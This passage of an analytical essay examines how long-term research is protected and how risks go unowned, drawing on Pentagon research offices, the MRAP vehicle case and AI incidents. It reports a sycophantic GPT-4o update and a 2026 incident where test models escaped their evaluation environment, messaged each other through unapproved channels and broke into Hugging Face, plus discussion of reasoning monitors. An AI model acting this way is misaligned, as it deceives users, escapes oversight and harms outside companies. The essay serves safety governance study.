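Having a separate office for basic research did not clearly keep its money from going to applied work. The Air Force ran all its 6.1 research through one office, while the Army, the Navy and DARPA each managed 6.1 and 6.2 in the same organizations. The 258 grants that JASON criticized came from the Air Force office, which had its own budget and staff but still, by JASON's strict test, funded a good deal of applied work. JASON had no Navy grants to compare, so the Air Force may still have done better than the others.

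The Pentagon at first withheld JASON's central criticism, that important parts of the basic research programs were "broken". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), the public learned of it when Congress quoted the report. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, later did its own review, which the Potomac Institute, a think tank, read as accepting the status quo. The institute suspected that such reviewers hesitate to criticize a system that has done the country so much good. In 2026 basic research still had its own budget code, but no later count has established how much of the work funded under it is basic.

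### Three offices with long horizons

#### The Office of Naval Research

President Truman approved the Office of Naval Research in 1946. The oceanographer Walter Munk, a member of JASON, recalled that in its first decades its project officers chose promising people more than promising projects and supported them for about a decade at a time. Some officers joined the research expeditions they paid for. Munk's own field had received this support, which may have biased his account, but the long grants are documented in many researchers' careers.

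The office later divided its portfolio by time horizon. It had fleet projects that took a year or two, a program for technology due in roughly three to five years, riskier prototypes that took longer, and "discovery and invention", which could look as far as 20 years ahead. This is one of the closest precedents for dividing AI safety work by horizon, since one organization held all the parts and could move money and people between them.

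Basic research, the longest-term part, had some protection because it had its own budget line. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, PB 2010 Navy RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) shows $377 million for its main basic research program in 2008 and about $414 million planned for 2010. But the office's leaders had told the National Research Council that "much if not all" of their basic research (6.1) would move on to applied research (6.2). If managers expect that of every project, they will tend to avoid projects that might lead nowhere, and the budget figures will not reflect the change.

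#### Army Futures Command

In 2018 the Army created Army Futures Command and put a single general in charge of planning its next generation of equipment. The plans centered on six priorities, including long-range missiles and new combat vehicles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in January 2019 that the Army had redirected more than $1 billion of science and technology money to those priorities.

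The command was separate, senior and well funded, but its priorities were types of equipment the Army already knew it wanted. Research that served none of those priorities became harder to justify than before. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving a "future systems" team a list of products to prepare for, which would protect the team but narrow what it looked for.

In October 2025 the Army merged the command with the one responsible for training and doctrine. Its separate existence had lasted seven years.

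#### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, created by President Nixon in 1973, compared American military strength with that of other countries, looking 20 to 30 years ahead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reported that the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million, and credited it with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance.

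Advising the secretary of defense directly helped protect the Office of Net Assessment. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until 2015 and served under secretaries from both parties. The office also cost too little to be worth cutting for the savings.

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled. Breaking Defense obtained the memo (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). According to Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, Hegseth intended to "rebuild it", and a spokesman said the new version would follow the department's strategic priorities. Such an office exists to look beyond immediate challenges, but the spokesman said resources should go to "the most pressing national security challenges".

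Sources conflict on what happened next. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, states that the department restored the office with a smaller budget. But the Department of Defense's (2026) August list of key officials puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both could be accurate if the office came back without its old senior post, in which case it would have lost much of the access that had protected it.

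### Which protections held

The budget codes lasted longest, through several wars and many secretaries of defense. In 2026 Congress could still use them to see how much went to science and technology, but they did less to guarantee an amount. Advisers have long recommended giving science and technology 3% of the defense budget, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress last did so in 2005. The 2025 share was 2.5%, a shortfall of roughly $4 billion. The Emerging Technologies Institute, part of a defense industry association, has suggested that steady funding may matter more than reaching 3%. Researchers can plan much more easily around a modest, steady budget than around one that fluctuates.

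The codes did least to protect the content of the research, because protecting it required someone to check it. The Pentagon's research director had the formal power to do this, and could recommend moving up to $10 million in each program or withhold money from the services. JASON found that directors rarely used these powers because they had too little time and staff, and because a delay could lead the Pentagon's budget office to take the money back, which would hurt the research they were trying to protect. The director had the duty and some of the authority of a risk owner, but not the resources.

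JASON also wanted to change who could trade long-term money away. It described managers who took research funds to avoid a three-month slip in a missile test, because the slip had an obvious cost and the lost research did not. It recommended that leaders responsible for buying and using weapons should advise on the 6.1 budget without deciding it. This goes further than a separate budget line, since it keeps the decision away from the people under the most pressure. (Ring-fenced budgets at AI companies raise the same question of who may break the fence.)

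JASON recounts how congressional staff and Pentagon superiors would ask the Office of Naval Research why it couldn't do nearly as well with 5% less money. To avoid having that argument every year, managers packaged more of the research into large programs with recognizable subjects, which were harder to cut. But many of those subjects were of increasingly short-term relevance, so in protecting the budget, the managers gave up some of the exploratory research it was supposed to fund.

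Budget size created a similar dilemma. Basic research received about $1.5 billion in 2008, a large sum for science but too small to hold the attention of the Pentagon's leaders. Combined with applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3), the total exceeded $11 billion and was much harder to ignore, but the larger programs then tended to dominate basic research. JASON saw a comparable risk in centralizing all basic research, which might then move away from anything the military services could use.

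Funding research for a fixed term helped long-term work, but appointing people for fixed terms could hurt it. The National Research Council listed stable funding for an agreed period as a mark of good basic research, and Munk's ten-year grants gave scientists time to fail and try again. But military officers typically had three years in a research post, too short to see a long project through, and promotion boards favored operational experience. DARPA's short appointments brought in fresh ideas and people who could take risks, but they also meant that a long-term program needed a new defender every few years.

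Other protections depended on one person. The Pentagon's budget request for 2009 raised basic research by 16%, to $1.7 billion, according to Shaffer (2008). Defense secretary Robert Gates initiated the increase, and JASON warned that any improvement would need to outlast the people in charge. The Office of Net Assessment had the strongest personal protection and lasted a decade after its founding director left, but it still needed each new secretary to want its advice. A secretary who didn't was able to close it with a single memo, whereas abolishing the 6.1 budget would have required the agreement of Congress.

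## How risks end up with no owner

A protected budget can keep long-term researchers at work for years, but it doesn't determine who must act when a risk they study appears in a product. If nobody has that job, the company has a coverage gap.

### Four ways a gap forms

A risk can end up without an owner in at least four ways:

- Nobody ever assigned it. Either no one thought of it or it fell outside every mandate, as overreliance on chatbots may have done under OpenAI's three mandates of 2023.
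- It moved from the future to the present without a hand-off. A long-term team was studying it in experimental models, and then it appeared in a product whose safety team had no test for it.
- It comes from an interaction between parts that different teams own. Suppose one team checks that an assistant remembers what users tell it, another checks that it gives sound medical advice, and both approve it. In a chat that a family shares, the assistant then brings up a diagnosis that one member had mentioned privately.
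- Two teams each assume the other has it. Both mandates mention the risk, so on paper it looks better covered than most.

Dividing teams by time horizon makes missing hand-offs more likely, because a long-term risk that comes true has to cross at least one boundary between teams. The other gaps can form under any division of work, including by product or type of risk.

Mutual assumption, where each team relies on the other to catch a risk, is the hardest gap to spot on an organization chart because overlap usually looks like extra safety. Suppose a team that knows it alone is responsible for a risk catches it 90% of the time. Suppose also that when two teams share the risk, each relaxes and catches it only 60% of the time. If their checks are independent, both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the single team. In this example, two teams do better than one only if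 each catches the risk more than about 68% of the time. If both rely on the same test, they will tend to miss the same things, and overlap helps even less.

### When a future risk becomes a present one

Suppose researchers notice a new behavior in an experimental model, such as hiding its mistakes from the user. A product based on that model will ship in three months, but a reliable release test for the behavior takes five months to build. If work on the test starts immediately and the company fixes the product as soon as the test is ready, users will be exposed to the behavior for two months.

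If the company halves the time to shipping, to a month and a half, exposure rises to three and a half months, although the safety staff are working exactly as fast as before. In general, exposure is the time it takes to hand the problem over, plus the time to build the test, minus the time until release. (If the result is negative, the test is ready before the product and nobody is exposed.)

| Months to release | Months to build the test | Months lost in the hand-off | Months of exposure |
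|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that the company also builds tests twice as fast, perhaps with the help of AI. Exposure then falls to one month, but a one-month delay in the hand-off doubles it. AI tools may make coding and testing much faster without helping two managers agree any sooner on who owns a risk, so the hand-off can become a larger share of the delay.

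If the company releases models more often, more of them will also go out before the test is ready. One model does with a release every three months, compared with three when there is a release every month and a half.

The company could instead hold the product back for two months, but someone would need the authority to delay the launch. Or the long-term team could start building the test before the behavior appears, which means predicting it. If only one in four predicted behaviors appears, the company will build four tests for each one it needs, which takes 20 months of work. That may well be worthwhile, but neither team has much reason to volunteer. The product team has a launch to prepare for, and the long-term team would have to spend research time on release tests that might never find anything.

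### Why companies forget how the parts connect

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) explained how a company full of experts can miss an interaction. In *Architectural Innovation*, they distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together, which they called architectural knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, companies form a group for each component, and the groups learn which of their colleagues' decisions affect them and which they can ignore. This saves time, but architectural knowledge becomes part of habits and lines of communication, and people stop examining it.

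Henderson and Clark studied companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines used to print circuits on silicon wafers. The technology went through several generations in about 25 years, and the leading firm in one generation usually did badly in the next, even though the new machines used mostly familiar components. Kasper Instruments led the market for machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. A later design left a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer. The parts were nearly the same, but accuracy now depended much more on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the rest of the machine. When customers complained about Kasper's version, the company's engineers blamed the customers' processing errors. They then examined a better machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

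AI companies face a similar problem when chatbots become agents, which work on a task for hours and use other software. Agents keep many of the chatbot's parts, including the underlying model, its training and the filters around it. But a filter that judges one answer at a time can easily miss harm that builds up over a hundred steps that are each harmless. Safety teams organized around the chatbot would have no established reason to discuss this kind of harm with each other.

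The comparison is limited because Henderson and Clark studied lost sales in one industry rather than accidents. Some leading firms may simply have lost to a better competitor.

Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination Neglect*, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on a change in technology. They argued that people organizing a task focus on dividing it up and give too little thought to putting the pieces back together. Each specialist then tries to improve one piece. Specialists also communicate badly with outsiders because they forget how much of their knowledge outsiders lack. A company that responds to a missed risk by hiring better people on both sides of the boundary may be repeating the mistake, since the hires improve each side's work without improving coordination between them.

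Heath and Staudenmayer drew on psychological research and examples from companies to help explain why gaps form. They did not count how often coordination failed, so their work does not show how common these gaps are.

### How little safety and ethics researchers work together

If specialists tend to neglect each other, those in different fields should rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined two communities that both want to prevent harm from AI. Safety researchers study topics such as deceptive models and catastrophic risk, while ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the harm current systems do. The split resembles the one Prunkl and Whittlestone described between long-term and near-term camps, but these communities are also separate professions with different training and methods.

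Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. Fewer than 10% of the papers were mixed.

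The researchers then built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group.

That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Just over half of the authors in the network counted as mixed, because each had papers that together matched keywords from both lists. The overall figure is also higher than those for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), perhaps because it counts a link between two mixed authors as staying within a group. It therefore doesn't easily support Roytburg and Miller's description of four in five collaborations as being between pure specialists.

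For their other measures, the researchers kept the network unchanged but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, to see how much separation would appear by chance.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the groups that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
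| Safety and ethics authors who can reach each other in five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few people connect the two communities, but they would connect almost any two groups in this network. The excess over chance is only about five percentage points for the top 1% and two for the top 5%. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because about a fifth fewer pairs can reach each other than expected from shuffled labels.

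Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship measures active collaboration and misses other kinds of exchange between researchers, such as reading and citing each other's work. They also left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers, including preprints and work from safety labs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field, and only 59 seriously tried to connect the two. However, a paper can count as not engaging simply because it never mentions the other field, and many narrow technical papers have no reason to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn about a more polite division, in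 which one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how they interact, so issues that belong to both can "fall through the cracks".

Neither study counted missed risks, and both covered published research rather than teams inside a company. People at the same company share managers and launches, so they probably mix more than academics who attend different conferences. But the results fit Jansen and colleagues' finding that separate units in ordinary firms did not develop more informal contact on their own.

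### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter and agree with users to an extreme degree. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

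AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy and had known about it for years. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, and showed that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. This suggested that training models on people's approval could make them more sycophantic. OpenAI had also published rules against sycophancy for its models.

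OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Before the release it had run several kinds of check:

- automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding
- safety tests, mainly for dangerous answers and misuse
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model
- a trial with a small share of users, comparing the new version with the old one

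None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of the release process. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

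The testers could object, but they had no power to stop the release, and they had only their impressions to set against measurements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about measured work applies here too, since a company that can measure how much users like a model but not whether it flatters them will tend to prioritize how much they like it. User approval was also a poor measure of this risk, because people often enjoy flattery.

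A missing hand-off and an interaction between changes combined in this case. The research on emotional reliance never led to a release test. Researchers had published tests for some forms of sycophancy well over a year earlier, so this wasn't a race against the release date, as it was in the invented example. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In particular, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

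The boundary between stages of development mattered most, because the research had not reached the people preparing the release. Time horizon played a smaller part, because OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team almost a year earlier and sycophancy was already affecting current models. Some researchers do, however, study sycophancy as an early form of a long-term problem, in which models learn to please their supervisors instead of telling them the truth.

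Placing a sycophancy researcher in the release team would probably have helped, because a failing test score would have made the testers' vague unease much harder to dismiss. But even that might not have been enough, since OpenAI had mostly used its tests for related problems, such as deception, to track progress rather than to block launches. After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the user trial looked good. That changes who can stop a launch, and a company could make the same change under almost any division of teams.

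### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on August 26, describe several earlier warnings.

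| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and saw unauthorized internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation, where they found models exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
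| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to the models' activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and realized that its own models were responsible |

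The models first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, about six weeks after OpenAI received its first warning, two weeks after its second and six days after its third. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its own part in the intrusion about a week after the worst of it.

The June warning is the most revealing because it shows that information got lost within incident response as well as between research and security. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders had already worked out that models were using an internal service to exchange messages. Eight days later, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

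It isn't clear exactly where it got lost. OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the behavior in May, or explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains nothing about its employees' reasoning. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an independent review, but according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, a period that excludes all three early warnings.

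The decision in June may have been more reasonable than it looks now. The evaluation tested how well models could hack, so responders had reason to expect activity that looked like hacking, and could honestly have concluded that no one was attacking them.

A different question might have produced a different answer. Suppose stopping the run would have cost $200,000 in lost work, and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.4%. But if a thousand similar alerts arrive every year and only one leads to a break-in, stopping for all of them would cost $200 million, four times as much as the break-in. Responders therefore need a way to tell which alerts are serious, and in June that would have required knowledge of both model misbehavior and computer security.

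### Safeguards that covered products but not research models

OpenAI protects its products with several layers of safeguards. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. Standing instructions and the software around the model keep it within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. None of these protections applied in the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some safeguards. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and a classifier that blocks hacking would have hidden them. This reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

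OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Both results come from tests run after the incident, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

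The gap in monitoring looks more like a risk that nobody had been assigned than one that two teams each thought the other was handling. Companies run many of their safety checks because a launch is coming, so they can skip those checks for a model that will never launch. OpenAI did test internal models for dangerous abilities, as its 2023 framework had required during training. But the danger in this case came from the testing itself, and containing a dangerous ability is a separate job from measuring it.

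The law has a similar boundary. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market. The duty may therefore not cover the research model that did most of the damage.

### OpenAI's plan for ownership and decision rights

OpenAI attributed its slow response partly to the range of expertise needed to recognize the problem. It wrote that the behavior of AI agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing it can take people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior). A security specialist may see a compromised server and repair it, as OpenAI did in early July, while an alignment researcher may see models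 cooperating when they should be working alone and worry about what they will do next.

OpenAI plans to add rules for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The rules will set out which behaviors staff must report, how serious each one is, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The company now also requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, during training and evaluations where the model can use tools.

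The most concrete change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. The new rule still depends on someone classifying the alert as severe, which staff may not have done in June.

The published plan describes owners without naming them. It includes a commitment to identify the necessary teams "with more specificity", so only a later document could show whether each risk now has an owner. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company and release to the public. This gives internal-only models their own stage, but it also creates two transitions between stages where a risk can be overlooked.

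### Whether a different division would have prevented the intrusion

The Hugging Face case had little to do with dividing teams by time horizon. By 2026 OpenAI no longer had a separate team for superhuman systems, and the models involved already existed. In a broader sense a hand-off was missing, because researchers had long discussed AI systems escaping human control as a future danger and OpenAI's security procedures had not caught up. But the monitors were missing because of a division between stages of development, and the response was slow partly because of a division between professions.

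Other companies' experience also suggests that OpenAI's team structure was not the main cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. If companies with different team structures had similar incidents, a shared practice, such as testing models with fewer safeguards than products have, is a more likely explanation. But the incidents may have differed in important ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

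If one manager had run both product safety and research, someone might have asked why the monitors covered only one of them. A single group responsible for models that get out of control, with both security and alignment staff, would have had a better chance of connecting what people saw in May, June and July.

There is also evidence that senior people knew about part of the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A Chinese account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that,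 according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

If that is right, people with the authority to improve the monitoring heard the warning and put the schedule first. The weak monitoring was then at least partly a choice, which is closer to crowding out than to a risk that neither team owned. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the official investigations into the incident should concentrate on management's decisions and the environment OpenAI designed, because talk of "rogue" models can hide both. Talk of coverage gaps could also hide management's decisions by making them look like oversights.

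Several US authorities are investigating the incident and can demand internal documents, so they may establish who decided what. Some of the people who know most about it have left OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company had fired safety staff involved in investigating the intrusion. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

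On the evidence so far, dividing the teams differently would probably have made the intrusion less likely, but not by as much as a rule that made people stop when they were unsure. By June 27, responders had already connected the suspicious activity to the evaluation and found the messages. Another team structure might have brought an alignment researcher into their discussion, but someone would still have needed the authority to stop the run and a reason to use it before any damage was visible.

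## Defense needs that fell between offices

The US Department of Defense has also had coverage gaps, which government auditors have documented after interviewing the people involved. Some gaps kept promising research from reaching the troops. The most notorious left troops in Iraq without protection that companies were already selling.

### The valley of death

Defense officials use the phrase "valley of death" for the gap between a technology that works in a trial and one that the armed services buy. Research offices stop paying once someone has shown that the technology works. Buying offices don't start paying until it has a line in the budget and a formal requirement, which is an approved statement of what the services need. In between, nobody has to pay for the engineering that would make the technology reliable enough to use.

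The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found this problem at DARPA, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). GAO concluded that DARPA's programs generally aim to prove what is possible rather than to refine and deliver equipment, while buyers may want more mature technology than researchers are willing to provide.

The budget calendar widens the gap. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) notes that almost two years can pass between proposing a project and funding it. Suppose a laboratory completes a successful trial in January 2027. If the Navy waits for the result before requesting money to buy the technology, the money may not arrive until late 2028, when the engineers will probably be working on something else. To have the money in January 2027, the Navy would have had to request it in early 2025, before anyone knew whether the technology worked. The long process gives Congress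 information it needs for oversight, so a faster one would make oversight harder.

The Pentagon has tried to fill the gap with special funds. In 2013 GAO identified 20 programs for moving technology out of research. Together they had committed about $7.9 billion over three years. Most chose fairly mature technologies, so they did less for technologies that had just passed a first trial. A program created in 2022 pays small companies to start production while they wait for money from the regular budget.

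Sometimes a technology lacks an owner as well as money. The Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting information among the military services, could benefit all of them. But it was unclear which service should take the lead, so the Pentagon's central research office had to take charge of the prototype.

### The request for mine-resistant vehicles

Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are heavy trucks that sit high off the ground and have V-shaped hulls to deflect explosions from below. The Humvee, the military's standard light vehicle, had a flat bottom and was vulnerable to mines. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2008), in *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process*, found that before the Iraq insurgency began in 2003, the Pentagon knew about MRAP-type designs and knew they could cut mine injuries by as much as 70% and prevent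 nearly all deaths. MRAPs were therefore past the research stage, and the table shows how long the remaining stages took.

| Date | Step | Vehicles and cost |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Marines in Iraq ask for blast-resistant vehicles for engineers, which arrive in October 2004 | 27 |
| February 2005 | Marine commanders urgently request MRAPs for general use | 1,169 |
| April 2005 | A joint task force on roadside bombs funds vehicles for bomb disposal teams | 122 for $92 million |
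| June 2005 | The Marine Corps decides to replace its Humvees in Iraq with armored ones | 1,809 for about $415 million |
| May and July 2006 | The commander in western Iraq asks for MRAPs through a joint process | 1,185 |
| May 2007 | The defense secretary makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority | |
| November 2008 | MRAPs shipped so far | 12,073 |
| June 2011 | MRAPs in war zones and on training bases | 27,000 for nearly $45 billion |

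The first purchase took only ten months, but it was for a few specialists. The February 2005 request was for vehicles to carry ordinary troops. Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, who signed it, wrote that Marines could not keep taking "serious and grave casualties" when companies already sold a solution, CBS News reported. At the price of the bomb disposal vehicles, about $755,000 each, the 1,169 vehicles he requested would have cost roughly $880 million, twice as much as the armored Humvees.

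Two Marine commands had to act on the MRAP request. Combat Development Command, which decides what equipment Marines need, was supposed to draw up a plan and send it to a council of senior officers. Systems Command, which buys the equipment, had already found nine suppliers. In June 2005 the commandant of the Marine Corps ordered the armored Humvees. Combat Development Command stopped work on the MRAP request that August.

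Nobody seems to have decided to reject the request. The commandant told the Inspector General's auditors that the Humvee order was never meant to stop the request. On August 8, a working group told the council that Systems Command was developing a solution, but Systems Command was waiting for an approved requirement. Officials at Combat Development Command believed that the Marines' Pacific headquarters had downgraded the request. The Pacific headquarters had no record of doing so and didn't think it had the authority to. The request stayed open in a tracking system until an information technology specialist closed it in November 2006.

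This is the kind of gap where each team assumes another is responsible for the risk. A newer, faster route also existed for urgent needs that affected several services. The Inspector General concluded that Combat Development Command should have asked Hejlik to use it, but the rules for that route didn't tell a service's own staff how to forward a request.

Hejlik later defended the Marine Corps. He told the auditors that armored Humvees were good enough for the threat in early 2005 and that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. The auditors replied that his request was marked urgent and given the highest priority. But Hejlik was right that the threat would change. Most early attacks hit vehicles from the side, where armor helped. In the summer of 2006, insurgents responded to the armored Humvees by planting more bombs underneath them. If the Marine Corps had started buying MRAPs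 in August 2005, it would have had about a year's head start on that change.

### Gates's crash program

Robert Gates became defense secretary in December 2006. In his memoir, *Duty* (Gates, 2014), he recounts learning about MRAP vehicles from a summary of a USA Today article. The article reported that no Marines had died in 300 attacks on MRAPs (Vanden Brook, 2011). Gates proposed a crash program to buy thousands of them, and no senior civilian or military official supported it.

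Gates went ahead anyway. The Inspector General dates the decision to May 2, 2007, while Christopher Lamb, a researcher at the National Defense University, puts it in March. On March 28, the Senate voted 98 to 0 to back another $1.5 billion for MRAPs. A passage from Gates's memoir, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Gates on Gates* (2014), places his decision more than a month after that vote, which fits the May date.

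According to Lamb's *Tell-Tale MRAPS* (2017), Gates carried out the program through cross-functional teams, which bring together people from different offices. The Pentagon had taken more than 26 months to get from Hejlik's request to a major program. It shipped the first 12,000 vehicles in the next 18 months.

The teams probably helped, but they also had a secretary who could overrule every service and a Congress eager to pay. Mid-level Marine officers proposed a large MRAP fleet to senior generals in March 2005. The assistant commandant liked the idea and ordered a review, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone carried out the review.

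### Whether future wars crowded out the present one

Gates thought the Pentagon was organized to plan for wars rather than to fight them. In a 2008 speech he accused it of "next-war-itis", a preference for what a future conflict might require (Los Angeles Times' *Win today's war, Gates says* (2008)). Leaders had assumed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would be short, so they kept spending on future weapons, according to ENN's *Gates names troop protection and care as top priority*. In an article quoted in Miles's *Gates* (2008), Gates also wrote that conventional programs took years to pursue a "99-percent solution", when troops fighting insurgents needed a 75% solution within months.

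If Gates was right, long-term work crowded out short-term work, the reverse of what usually worries people about AI safety teams. Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps, made a similar argument in an internal study. His *MRAP Procurement Case Study* (2007) has a section on the non-urgent alternatives that Marine developers pursued. 6abc's *Study* (2008) reports his conclusion that officials saw MRAPs as a threat to programs developing other vehicles. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2007) had also heard that military leaders feared having to cut existing programs to pay for MRAPs.

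Congress was adding about $200 billion a year for the wars, but Lamb points out that Army and Marine leaders chose not to request any of it for MRAPs. They may have worried about what would happen when that money ran out. Gates warned that programs paid for this way, including MRAPs, were at risk of cuts in a budget shortfall (Air University's *Gates seeks to shift thinking on budget war*).

The auditors' account doesn't entirely support Gates. The order for armored Humvees, also an urgent purchase for troops in Iraq, stopped the MRAP request in 2005. Concern for future wars may explain why generals didn't reopen the question, but the MRAP was competing directly with a cheaper and quicker answer to the same problem.

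Some critics think Gates overcorrected. *Gates on Gates* argues that the Pentagon spent at least $50 billion on vehicles with little use outside those wars and should have considered them together with the Army's future combat vehicle. General James Conway, the next commandant, called the program "the right thing to do", but worried that such heavy trucks would make the Marines slower to deploy. He could not say what the Marines would do with the trucks in five or ten years, and suggested shrink-wrapping them and parking them somewhere.

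Preparation for the future continued alongside the program. In June 2010 Gates said that about half of the procurement budget still went to long-term modernization, according to the American Forces Press Service (2010). He had also pushed for more basic research, so he objected mainly to large weapons programs.

Government Executive's *Gates vs. Pentagon Procurement Bureaucracy* (2008) reported that Gates said modernization programs had deep-rooted support in the Pentagon's budget and bureaucracy, among weapons makers and in Congress. Long-term safety research at AI companies has no comparable backers. The MRAP case suggests that work with money and powerful supporters tends to take priority, whether its benefits are near or distant.

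### How many lives the vehicles saved

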